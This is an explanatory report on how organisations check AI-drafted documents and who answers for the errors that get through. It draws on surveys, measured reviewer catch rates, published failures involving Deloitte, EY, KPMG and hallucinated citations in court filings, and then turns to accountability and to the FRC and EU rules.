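Some of the methods offer less protection than they seem to. A financial consultant gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the answers, but tests of AI checkers show that different models often make the same mistakes. The founder of a business development firm reworded drafts until readers would struggle to tell that AI was involved. That may protect the firm's reputation, but it doesn't correct errors, and it removes a reason for the client to check.

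A trainer in the power sector warned that people can't review AI output on subjects they don't know. A partner in a supplies business used AI to help write a joint proposal in an unfamiliar field and judged the result better than what experienced people had contributed. Nobody independently assessed the proposal, so the partner's satisfaction isn't evidence that it was right.

The people interviewed generally saw the final responsibility as theirs. One research and development lead was happy for AI to analyse financial data but would never let it make a financial decision alone. The head of an outdoor recreation company insisted that someone check the facts before a draft was used. In businesses this small, the person who uses the tool often also deals with the client, and 12 of the 27 owned or had founded their firm. They would lose the client if the work was wrong, and had no CIO to hold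 responsible. This may be why they sounded much surer than the workers in Asana's survey, though nobody has compared the two groups directly.

The interviews are good evidence of people's reasons but weak evidence of how well they check. Some participants showed how they used the tools, but the researchers relied mainly on what people told them and did not measure how many errors the checks caught. People who send drafts without reading them may also be reluctant to admit it.

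### Confidence and measured catch rates

Top executives tend to be more confident in AI than their staff. In Workiva's survey, 84 per cent of executives were at least somewhat confident in unreviewed output, compared with 76 per cent of practitioners. Accounting Today's *Lack of governance coordination on AI costing companies* describes a poll by the software company WalkMe that found a much wider gap. In that poll, 61 per cent of executives trusted AI for complex work, while only 9 per cent of workers trusted it for high-impact work. Some of this gap must come from the difference in wording, since complex work can have little impact.

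The pattern was reversed among Macabacus's users. Forty-three per cent of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29 per cent of their seniors. Senior staff in finance review what juniors produce, so they see the mistakes, whereas a chief executive mostly sees finished reports. Confidence may depend less on rank than on how often someone has to correct the work.

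Survey answers also depend on the options offered. In a Connext Global survey of US adults, reported by HR Dive, 17 per cent called workplace AI reliable without human oversight. Another 35 per cent thought it reliable with light review, and a further 35 per cent with dedicated oversight. Workiva asked executives how confident they were in AI without review, so an executive could express some confidence and still want a person to read the annual report.

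The experiments agree with the surveys that people can trust AI output while missing its errors, as most of the physicians in Biro's study did. The surveys are much less informative about whether review works. A company whose staff read everything but catch only 44 per cent of the errors, as the teaching experts did, would count among the 27 per cent in McKinsey's survey that review all content, and so would appear to follow good practice.

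Measured catch rates also help to judge the Macabacus answers. Suppose someone sends out one AI-drafted document a week for 50 weeks, and 4 per cent of the drafts contain an error. If review catches 44 per cent of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through during the year is 68 per cent. At 82 per cent, the highest catch rate for people in the planted-error experiments, the chance is still 30 per cent. So it was reasonable for the 62 per cent to suspect that an error had got through, even if most of them couldn't point to one.

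The 38 per cent who were confident that no errors had got out are harder to believe. To be 95 per cent sure of that after 50 documents, a person would have to catch about 97 per cent of the errors, and still about 90 per cent if only 1 per cent of the drafts were wrong.

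## Published failures and what the inquiries found

Most people who suspect that an AI error has slipped out never find out. A few organisations have had to explain one publicly, and outsiders can sometimes work out from the letters, corrections and court orders how the error was missed. Deloitte Australia's case is the best documented because two government departments released their correspondence with the firm.

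### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025.

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had approved one use in advance, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. At the end, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The known errors probably came from these two small jobs.

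Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, even if it sounds like tidying up, and the tools supplied false ones. The published report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, probably introduced when a tool shortened the case summary.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the problem. Paoli (2025) explains in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge saw a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a title outside her field, and knew at once that it was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the questions a journalist sent it on 22 August about four works. Two were books Crawford never wrote, one of which the report cited on five pages. A third, a 2012 journal article, did not appear to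 exist.

The fourth reference had a real author, Terry Carney, and the right issue of the right journal, but the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited it to justify a principle of software design, while Carney's article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare, so it would have been irrelevant even with the correct title.

A fairly simple check could have caught the invented works. Deloitte's team had given the AI tool the complete source list along with the draft citations. If that list was sound, a program could have flagged any work in the finished footnotes that wasn't on it.

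### Two accounts of the review

Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, and that this review "corrected some errors" but missed others. On 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) to the employment department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

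Deloitte needs a better process if the September account is right, because its staff followed the existing one and it wasn't good enough. If the October account is right, the process may be fine, but the firm has to make sure people follow it. The accounts could both be true if somebody looked over the citations without doing the review the firm required, which seems the most likely explanation. Deloitte says its training tells staff to check all AI output against source materials, and anyone who had looked for Crawford's two books would have found that they didn't exist. The review claimed in the September letter also covers only the code-analysis tool and MyAssist, although the team had used ordinary ChatGPT for the late jobs as well. That omission may just be loose drafting.

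The client, the employment department, also disputed Deloitte's claim in the September letter that it had told the department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that Deloitte staff had apologised immediately but had described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and never mentioned AI. She asked for the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the original contract value.

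Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review. The firm sent corrected versions on 26 September and maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. The corrected report disclosed the approved code-analysis tool, but Deloitte's list of changes included no such disclosure for the tools used on the citations. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, so the September review had left something to fix, perhaps only something minor.

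The *Australian Financial Review* article *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, reposted on the blog amediadragon (2025), reports that the partner responsible was leaving and that the department's head believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), the Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers.

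### Deloitte's health plan in Canada

In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan by Deloitte Canada that cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in the plan to papers that did not exist or could not be found.

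The newspaper checked the citations by asking the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study the plan attributed to it and had never had the financial data to do one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a health researcher, said another paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. A third citation had a working link to an unrelated article, so software that tested only whether links worked would have passed it.

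In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte said that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that the corrections did not affect its findings. The claim about its findings is more convincing for the plan's model for forecasting staff numbers, which doesn't depend on those papers and which the health department later described as the plan's main value. But Deloitte had cited MacLeod's supposed study as evidence that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones, and that conclusion now needs another source.

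Ten days after the story appeared, the province began changing its contract templates. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that bidders must now declare every intended use of AI, and that the government may audit how they use it. The Australian case suggests a weakness in relying on declarations. Deloitte's team there had declared the use of AI that sounded risky, but the errors came from another use that sounded like formatting. A supplier may not think of such a task as using AI, or may decide to use AI for it long after signing the declaration.

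A resident complained about the plan to the province's accounting regulator, which decided it had no jurisdiction. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, explains that the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company, while the regulator oversees a separate accounting firm with the same brand.

### Withdrawn studies by EY and KPMG

EY and KPMG, which with Deloitte and PwC make up the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks, each withdrew a study in 2026 after an investigation by GPTZero. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, and promotes it at the end of both investigations. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding many errors, although anyone can repeat most of its checks.

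EY Canada's 44-page study of fraud in loyalty programmes, which was not client work, named two partners and a senior manager as authors. In May 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* listed sources cited in the study, attributed to Forbes, Gartner and others, that did not exist or had broken links. EY removed the study and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it.

Published counts of the bad citations differ. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* gives 16 of 27, or 59 per cent, while National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* gives more than 70 per cent of the same 27. The higher figure may have been confused with an estimate of how much of the text was AI-generated. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes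 a press release whose subject line called the study 72 per cent AI-generated, which describes the writing and not the citations. The figure of 16 also combines different faults. For one dead link, GPTZero wrote that the article either never existed or had since disappeared, but still labelled it hallucinated.

One error was an internal contradiction. The executive summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30 to 50 per cent went unused. Page 10 valued the unused points alone at $200 billion, which implies a total of at least $400 billion. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, points out that a basic comparison of the figures would have exposed the error.

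EY's study attributed the second figure to a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same false citation in a blog post published six months earlier. A reviewer who searched for the McKinsey report might have found the blog post and taken it as confirmation. The study could now mislead others in the same way. A newspaper article that cited it ran in more than 60 Australian papers, and GPTZero got three AI chatbots to repeat its claims.

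In October 2025, KPMG published a report on companies that use AI agents to serve customers. In its second *Chasing the Hallucinations* article, published in June 2026, GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 were altered versions of real sources, usually with a reworded title, and 12 were too vague to identify. Most of the sources were probably not invented, since GPTZero found a likely match for 33 of the 45. GPTZero nevertheless described 40 of the titles as fake, and City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* repeats that description.

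GPTZero also compared those 33 sources with the claims that KPMG had attached to them, and the results are more worrying than the titles.

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered but identifiable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 altered ones did. The numbers are small and the judgements are GPTZero's, but they suggest that correcting the reference list would have left most of the problem in place. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI as evidence that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what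 KPMG wrote about them.

GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the report. Ghani thinks such reports were almost certainly reviewed, but assumes the reviews were too vague. Outsiders can't tell from a finished report how it was checked. They would need the firms' records of who checked what, and neither EY nor KPMG has had to release letters like those in the Australian case.

### Invented authorities in court

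Courts provide many more cases, because lawyers file their work publicly and an opponent has a strong incentive to check it. Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who also offers an automated reference checker, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases worldwide in the database on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587.

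| American cases involving lawyers | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Decided in 2023 | 4 |
| Decided in 2024 | 14 |
| Decided in 2025 | 207 |
| Decided in 2026, to 12 October | 361 |
| With a professional sanction | 116 |
| With a payment ordered | 158 |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though both figures include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties. Many of the 2,184 cases in the database ended with a warning rather than a sanction.

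Some courts have based the penalty partly on how the lawyer responded. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It similarly suggested that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing.

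A third case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, concerned what counts as a correction. The lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were meant to support, and the judge called this a cover-up. The same standard would be useful for consulting reports. A firm that removes a false citation should have to find another source for the claim or remove the claim too.

Courts rarely learn which tool produced the errors. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

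The lawyer who signs a brief may not be the person who used AI to draft it. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals paid a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief. The lawyer read, finalised and filed the brief, which still contained invented authorities and quotations.

Hopkins describes a better check in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. Someone had filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers ordered an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the filed transcripts. They could not have established this by rereading the filed documents.

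### A corrected draft that nobody filed

Sometimes a reviewer finds the errors and the organisation still sends them out. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer filed a petition full of false citations. He said that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and that he then verifies every citation. He said he had checked this petition and removed the false citations, but had then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

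The judges did not accept this as an excuse. They had already dismissed the petition, and on 12 August 2026 they referred the lawyer to the Florida Bar, which can discipline him. They also said he had "allegedly" done the earlier checking, because he had given them only a document that he said was the corrected draft.

Hopkins treats the case as a failure of version control and recommends tying each approval to one version. The hash that protects an audit trail from tampering could do this. The lawyer's software would record the approved draft's hash and block the filing of any draft with a different one. A timestamped record of the hashes could also have shown the court when he made his corrections. The lawyer instead promised to confirm in future that he has the right draft, which relies on him not repeating the mistake.

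Filing the corrected draft would have avoided the false citations, but the judges noted that it still left out the cases establishing that they had no power to hear such a petition, which had been settled since at least 1979. Checking the AI's citations one by one, as the lawyer described, does not reveal missing cases.

Errors can also enter after the authors have finished, when their own checks can no longer catch them. Newfoundland and Labrador had a second scandal in 2025, over AI-generated errors in a ten-year plan for its schools. The plan's two authors said someone in the government had probably introduced the errors after they submitted their draft, and a later statement by the education department appeared to support them.

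### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where the error entered | Which check failed | Who found it | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte Australia | AI tools completed citations and probably added a quotation to a case summary | Review of the AI output against sources | A university researcher | Deloitte refunded about A$97,600 and the government bore the rest |
| Deloitte Canada | AI use on citations | Confirming that the cited papers existed | Journalists, with help from the supposed authors | The province paid nearly C$1.6 million, and Deloitte did not say whether it would refund any |
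| EY Canada | Probably AI drafting, with one false citation also found in an earlier blog post | Checking sources, and comparing figures within the study | GPTZero | No client, but EY lost the study and some reputation |
| KPMG | Probably an AI research tool | Comparing claims with their sources | GPTZero, with verification by the *Financial Times* | No known refund, but the organisations it described had to dispute false claims |
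| JMOR | The AI's first draft | Making sure that the approved version was the one filed | The court | The lawyer faces possible discipline |

The causes in the table are less certain than they look. Deloitte reported the cause of its own failure, while GPTZero inferred the causes at the other two firms from the pattern of errors, with some help from its AI detector. The lawyer in JMOR is the only source for how the wrong draft reached the court.

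In all four consulting cases, an outsider found the errors after publication. This took about seven weeks for the Australian report and between six and eight months for the Canadian health plan and KPMG's report. The two governments that had bought reports published them without finding the errors. Outsiders could find them only because the documents were public, and much of what consultants write is confidential.

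Outsiders can also find some errors more easily than others. Anyone can search for a cited book and find that it doesn't exist, but only someone with the client's data can tell that a cost estimate is wrong. Invented citations therefore dominate the known cases, though they may be a small part of the errors that organisations send out. Large firms also face more scrutiny. GPTZero automatically scans public reports from major consulting firms and publishes its findings one report at a time, while a false citation by a small consultancy would probably not make the news. The known cases are therefore no evidence that the Big Four make more errors than their competitors.

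The number of published failures depends on more than the error rate:

published failures = outputs × error rate × share of bad outputs that someone exposes

Suppose courts issue 400 decisions in a year about filings in which lawyers cited invented legal authorities. Lawyers made 800 such filings if courts expose half of them, or 20,000 if courts expose one in 50. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI.

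The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) puts the worldwide total in Charlotin's database at 712 in late December 2025, which means the total had tripled in less than ten months. More people were probably using AI to write filings, but judges and opponents had also learned to look for invented cases, and more of them knew where to report one.

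In October 2025, Australia's Department of Finance asked how Deloitte had assured itself that its other work did not contain similar errors. A collection of known scandals cannot answer that question, but Deloitte could check by looking up every source cited in a random sample of its recent reports.

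## Who answers for an output that nobody could fully check

Suppose our hypothetical organisation cuts its checking time from half an hour per document to 15 minutes. Checking all 10,000 documents it produces each month would still take 2,500 hours, which is the work of about 17 full-time reviewers, and it employs two. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the two can check 1,200 documents properly (12 per cent) or spend 108 seconds on every document.

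Lijo's search formula gives a rough comparison of the two options. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, a 15-minute check finds 95 per cent of errors and a 108-second check finds 30 per cent. With 400 bad documents in the month, the reviewers would catch about 46 by checking 1,200 documents properly and about 121 by skimming every document, so more than two-thirds of the bad documents would go out either way. The formula probably overstates how well skimming works, because it assumes that reviewers can start finding errors immediately, and opening the client's file might take all 108 seconds.

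If the two reviewers sign all 10,000 documents, their signatures can't mean that they checked each one properly. The signatures could mean that the reviewers trust the process, or that they accept the consequences if a document is wrong. Clients will probably assume that somebody checked. The Australian government presumably assumed this about Deloitte's report when it received it. The firm later apologised for not following its own review process.

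### Who could be accountable

The simplest rule is that whoever signs a document answers for it, whatever tool produced it. Professions already work this way. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) points out that a lawyer remains responsible for a filed brief even if somebody has perfectly verified the AI's citations. Bara argues that every output should have a named owner, because if only a "process" is accountable, nobody has enough incentive to keep the checks good.

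This rule works well when signers control how much they sign. A lawyer who can't check a brief in time can ask for an extension or turn down the next client. Our reviewers have 5,000 documents each and no say in the number. Even if the threat of dismissal raised their catch rate from 30 to 40 per cent, 240 bad documents would still go out. That increase may be optimistic, since a bonus for accuracy made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

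An alternative is to hold the organisation accountable, because its managers decided on the volume and the staffing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, slightly more than the 250 documents a day that each of our reviewers would face. It argues that under EU and Indian data protection law, the organisation remains accountable, and human oversight is only one of the controls it has to provide. Hasty approvals are therefore evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. This argument is legally untested, because no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent works for and the person who reviews the agent's work.

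The arithmetic supports this position better than the first. However, an organisation can accept blame as a whole without anyone in it changing anything, so someone inside it still has to answer for the decision to send out 10,000 documents with two reviewers.

The AI supplier could share the responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, describes suppliers that disclaim responsibility for any harm their systems cause. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake gets the blame. But our organisation's supplier did not choose the volume of output or the number of reviewers, and in an earlier example six of eight bad documents came from the organisation's own outdated prompt. It seems fair to hold the supplier responsible for what only it could have prevented or disclosed, such as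 a model update that raised the error rate without warning.

Perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what those machines will do, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

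After an audit, our organisation can predict that about 400 documents will be wrong, though not which ones. People decided to send them out knowing this, so Matthias's argument doesn't excuse the decision. The argument is stronger for a new kind of error that careful testing gave no reason to expect. Even then, it mainly concerns blame, and an organisation can owe a client an explanation and a refund without anyone being to blame. Giving up the machine is also more realistic for a single task than for society, since people could write the most consequential documents themselves.

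The most defensible arrangement probably combines the first three positions. The organisation answers to clients for all 10,000 documents and can seek compensation from the supplier for failures the supplier caused. Internally, the manager who set the volume answers for errors the reviewers had no time to find, and each reviewer answers for the documents they could check properly.

### Moral crumple zones

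In practice, when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so operators had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters and had workers cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts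 that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that people blamed them rather than the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do.

Our reviewers are in a similar position, with a fluent document on the screen, the evidence in another file and 108 seconds to decide. If a bad letter causes harm, the log will show which reviewer approved it, but probably not which manager decided that two reviewers were enough. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) looks for evidence of human responsibility in the records of software projects and finds the crumple-zone pattern in their documentation. It also notes that such records cover the person who acts but not the forum that can question them. An organisation could reduce this bias by recording decisions about volume and staffing in the same audit trail as approvals.

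Some people blamed for a faulty output are "moral crumple zones", meaning they take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Others could have prevented it. Many of the lawyers who filed invented cases, for example, could have looked the cases up first. A useful test is whether the person could have held the output back until they had checked it. Punishing someone who couldn't do that doesn't give the next reviewer more time to check.

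### The FRC's four safeguards

A reviewer with too little time matters less if the organisation has other ways to prevent errors. The FRC's guidance of 27 March 2026 gives accounting firms four kinds of safeguard:

- designing the tool well for its intended use
- certifying it, which includes testing its output
- training staff and setting rules for when and how they use it
- having people review its output or oversee it while it works

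Firms can do less testing, staff training or review of outputs if they do more of the others. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to the output they will get, so reviewers may need to do more. Firms usually can't examine the data a supplier used to train its model, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) suggests that this may affect how much testing they need. It also says that some testing, training and review may be appropriate for every tool.

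This can be a good trade. If our organisation improved its prompts and reduced the error rate from 4 to 1 per cent, it would keep 300 bad documents a month from clients. Without that improvement, reviewers would have to catch 75 per cent of errors to achieve the same result, a higher share than people caught for most kinds of planted error.

The guidance doesn't give figures like these and leaves the balance to each firm's professional judgement. This suits many kinds of tools but makes it hard to show that a firm got the balance wrong. Some safeguards may also be weaker than they look. For example, training did not stop bad advice from misleading the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

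The FRC says that reviewers need the competence to identify the errors a tool might make. General accounting knowledge is enough for some tools, while others need a specialist, and knowing the company under audit helps. The reviewer should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its purpose. This may involve forming an independent view, for instance by making their own list of the company's risks and comparing it with the AI's, which even the most competent reviewer could not do in 108 seconds.

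One of the FRC's illustrative examples is a tool that summarises board minutes for auditors. The tool numbers the passages so that it can cite them, then summarises each meeting separately before looking for themes across the year. Specialists write its prompts, instructing it to include anything it is unsure about, and the imaginary firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors. Even with these protections, the auditor must read the minutes and look more closely at passages that contradict what they knew about the company or affect their assessment of its risks.

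The firm considers whether a more complex tool could make reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough. The auditor still reads the minutes, so the firm can accept more errors in testing than it otherwise would, but the tool may save little reading time. Its main benefit is to direct the auditor to the important passages and perhaps reveal something they would have missed. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool and how its output affected their work and conclusions.

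In another example, the firm relies much more on testing. A tool scores each of a company's sales contracts for risk and selects those above a threshold for auditors to examine. Nobody has to check every score. Auditors consider whether the selection fits their understanding of the company, and the tool refers low-confidence cases to them. The firm can compensate for the tool's mistakes by lowering the threshold, so that auditors examine more contracts.

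In the FRC's contract example, the tool only selects which contracts to examine, and auditors then test those contracts themselves. The example therefore doesn't support sending unread documents to clients, even though our organisation would need far fewer reviewers if it copied the example.

The guidance does not settle who answers for errors when one safeguard replaces another, although different people are usually responsible for each. If a firm cuts review because its tests went well, whoever approved the tests should answer for the errors that a fuller review would have caught. Otherwise, the reviewer remains accountable for errors they no longer have time to find.

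### Current rules

The American rules for auditors and lawyers in the table come from Hydari and Muzaffar's summary. The AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July. The duties under the act come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, a web page with that article's text. The date for product liability comes from the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

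| Rule | Applies | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCAOB standard on audit documentation (2004) | Now | Auditors must keep records that support their conclusions and allow others to review them |
| American Bar Association guidance on generative AI (2024) | Now | Lawyers should use AI competently, protect confidential information, supervise the work and verify output appropriately |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 | Organisations that use such systems must assign suitable people to oversee them and keep automatic logs for at least six months |
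| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | The same duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | To products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Manufacturers are liable for certain harm from defective products, including software, even without fault |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU also softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that learning.

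Under Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article sets no limit on how much one person may oversee, and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator would have to argue that a reviewer given 108 seconds per document lacks the necessary support. That argument seems strong, but most AI-drafted letters and reports probably don't come from systems the act classes as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to them.

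EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the Product Liability Directive. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the directive covers AI and other software, and victims can claim for psychological harm as well as damaged property. It does less for someone who only loses money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A client who misses a deadline because of our organisation's letter would therefore probably have to rely on the contract or prove negligence.

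The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build, sell and use a system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 26 October that lawmakers disagreed about bringing such rules back. Stronger liability might also make it harder for companies to undercut each other by checking less.

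Responsibility can be clearer when customers use an AI system directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger read in a chatbot's reply that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's reply. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. But if a company is liable for output that nobody reviewed, it probably shouldn't be able to escape liability by hiring an overworked reviewer.

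### Which work stays inside the firm

Legal duties also affect which work an organisation can hand to outsiders. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that firms won't buy in more of their work where somebody has to defend the result, even though AI agents make it cheaper to combine services from many companies. In their account, a firm can hand over the task, but the evidence, the review and the sign-off stay with whoever is accountable, a limit they call the accountability boundary.

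Their theory depends mainly on verification cost and on whether responsibility can move to another party, for example through a warranty, certification or insurance. They include in verification cost the cost of establishing that an output can be defended. If verification is cheap and responsibility can move, the firm can buy the work as a component. Otherwise, the firm keeps control. Many jobs contain some work of each kind, so the firm buys one part and keeps the rest.

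| Work | Verification cost | Can responsibility move? | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting data from documents | Low | Yes | Buy |
| Finding legal authorities | Low | Yes | Buy |
| Reaching an audit conclusion | High | Hardly | Keep |
| Supporting clinical decisions | High | Hardly | Keep |
| Drafting and filing a legal document | Low to moderate for the draft, high for the filing | Not for the filing | Buy the drafting, keep the filing |
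| Scoring and approving a supplier | Moderate for the score, high for the approval | Not for the approval | Buy the score, keep the approval |

Hydari and Muzaffar chose these examples for contrast and have not tested the theory on data. Their rating for legal research looks doubtful. It is easy to confirm that a case exists but hard to confirm that the search found every relevant one, as the corrected draft in the JMOR case showed.

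The theory also predicts a hidden problem when firms get the boundary wrong. A prompt can contain a business rule, such as when to refer a claim to a manager. If employees write such prompts informally, the organisation accumulates rules with no owner, version history or tests. Hydari and Muzaffar call this "rule debt" and expect it to fall on whoever is still responsible for the decisions, usually the customer. The wrong fee threshold in an earlier example is a small case of it, and the model's supplier had no reason to notice the mistake.

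The boundary between the work firms keep and the work they buy in can move. US financial firms were able to automate investment advice partly because they remained registered advisers and had guidance from the securities regulator on how to oversee their algorithms. Better verification tools, certification or insurance could likewise let firms buy in work that they now keep, while a serious failure could have the opposite effect.

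### Ways to organise responsibility

Bara's named owner does not have to read every output. When an AI system works fairly independently, the owner may only need to verify that the monitoring worked. Our organisation could therefore name an owner for each prompt instead of each document. With forty prompts, each owner would be responsible for an average of 250 documents a month, and could correct an error in the prompt once for all of them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. The organisation also needs records of what the named reviewer may decide, when they should intervene and to whom they can escalate a problem. An owner who can't stop a prompt from running would take the blame for errors they had no power to prevent.

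Limits on volume address the shortage of time more directly. Bara recommends budgeting time for checking before a team accepts work. If the team can't spare the time, it should change the plan rather than reduce the checks. Any team member can withdraw some of an AI system's independence without formal approval, but restoring it takes several cycles of good results. At 15 minutes per document, each of our reviewers could check at most 600 documents a month. A manager who wanted more than 1,200 fully reviewed in a month would have to hire someone or delay the rest.

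Bara suggests that teams with no earlier data start by checking 20 per cent of any work that people review only by sampling. For us, that would mean checking 2,000 documents a month, which would take 500 hours, but our two reviewers have only 300 hours between them. A random sample of about 300 documents would be enough to show whether the error rate is near 4 per cent or near 1 per cent. Bara himself recommends statistical quality control once a team has enough data.

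An organisation can also reserve some decisions for people. Bara would keep AI out of work where an error could do serious legal, financial or physical harm and the result is hard to verify. Hydari and Muzaffar give a less strict example, in which Walmart let an AI system negotiate with suppliers within set limits while people controlled the limits and approvals. Reserving a decision offers little protection if the person responsible simply accepts the AI's recommendation, so that person needs the evidence and enough time to reach a different answer.

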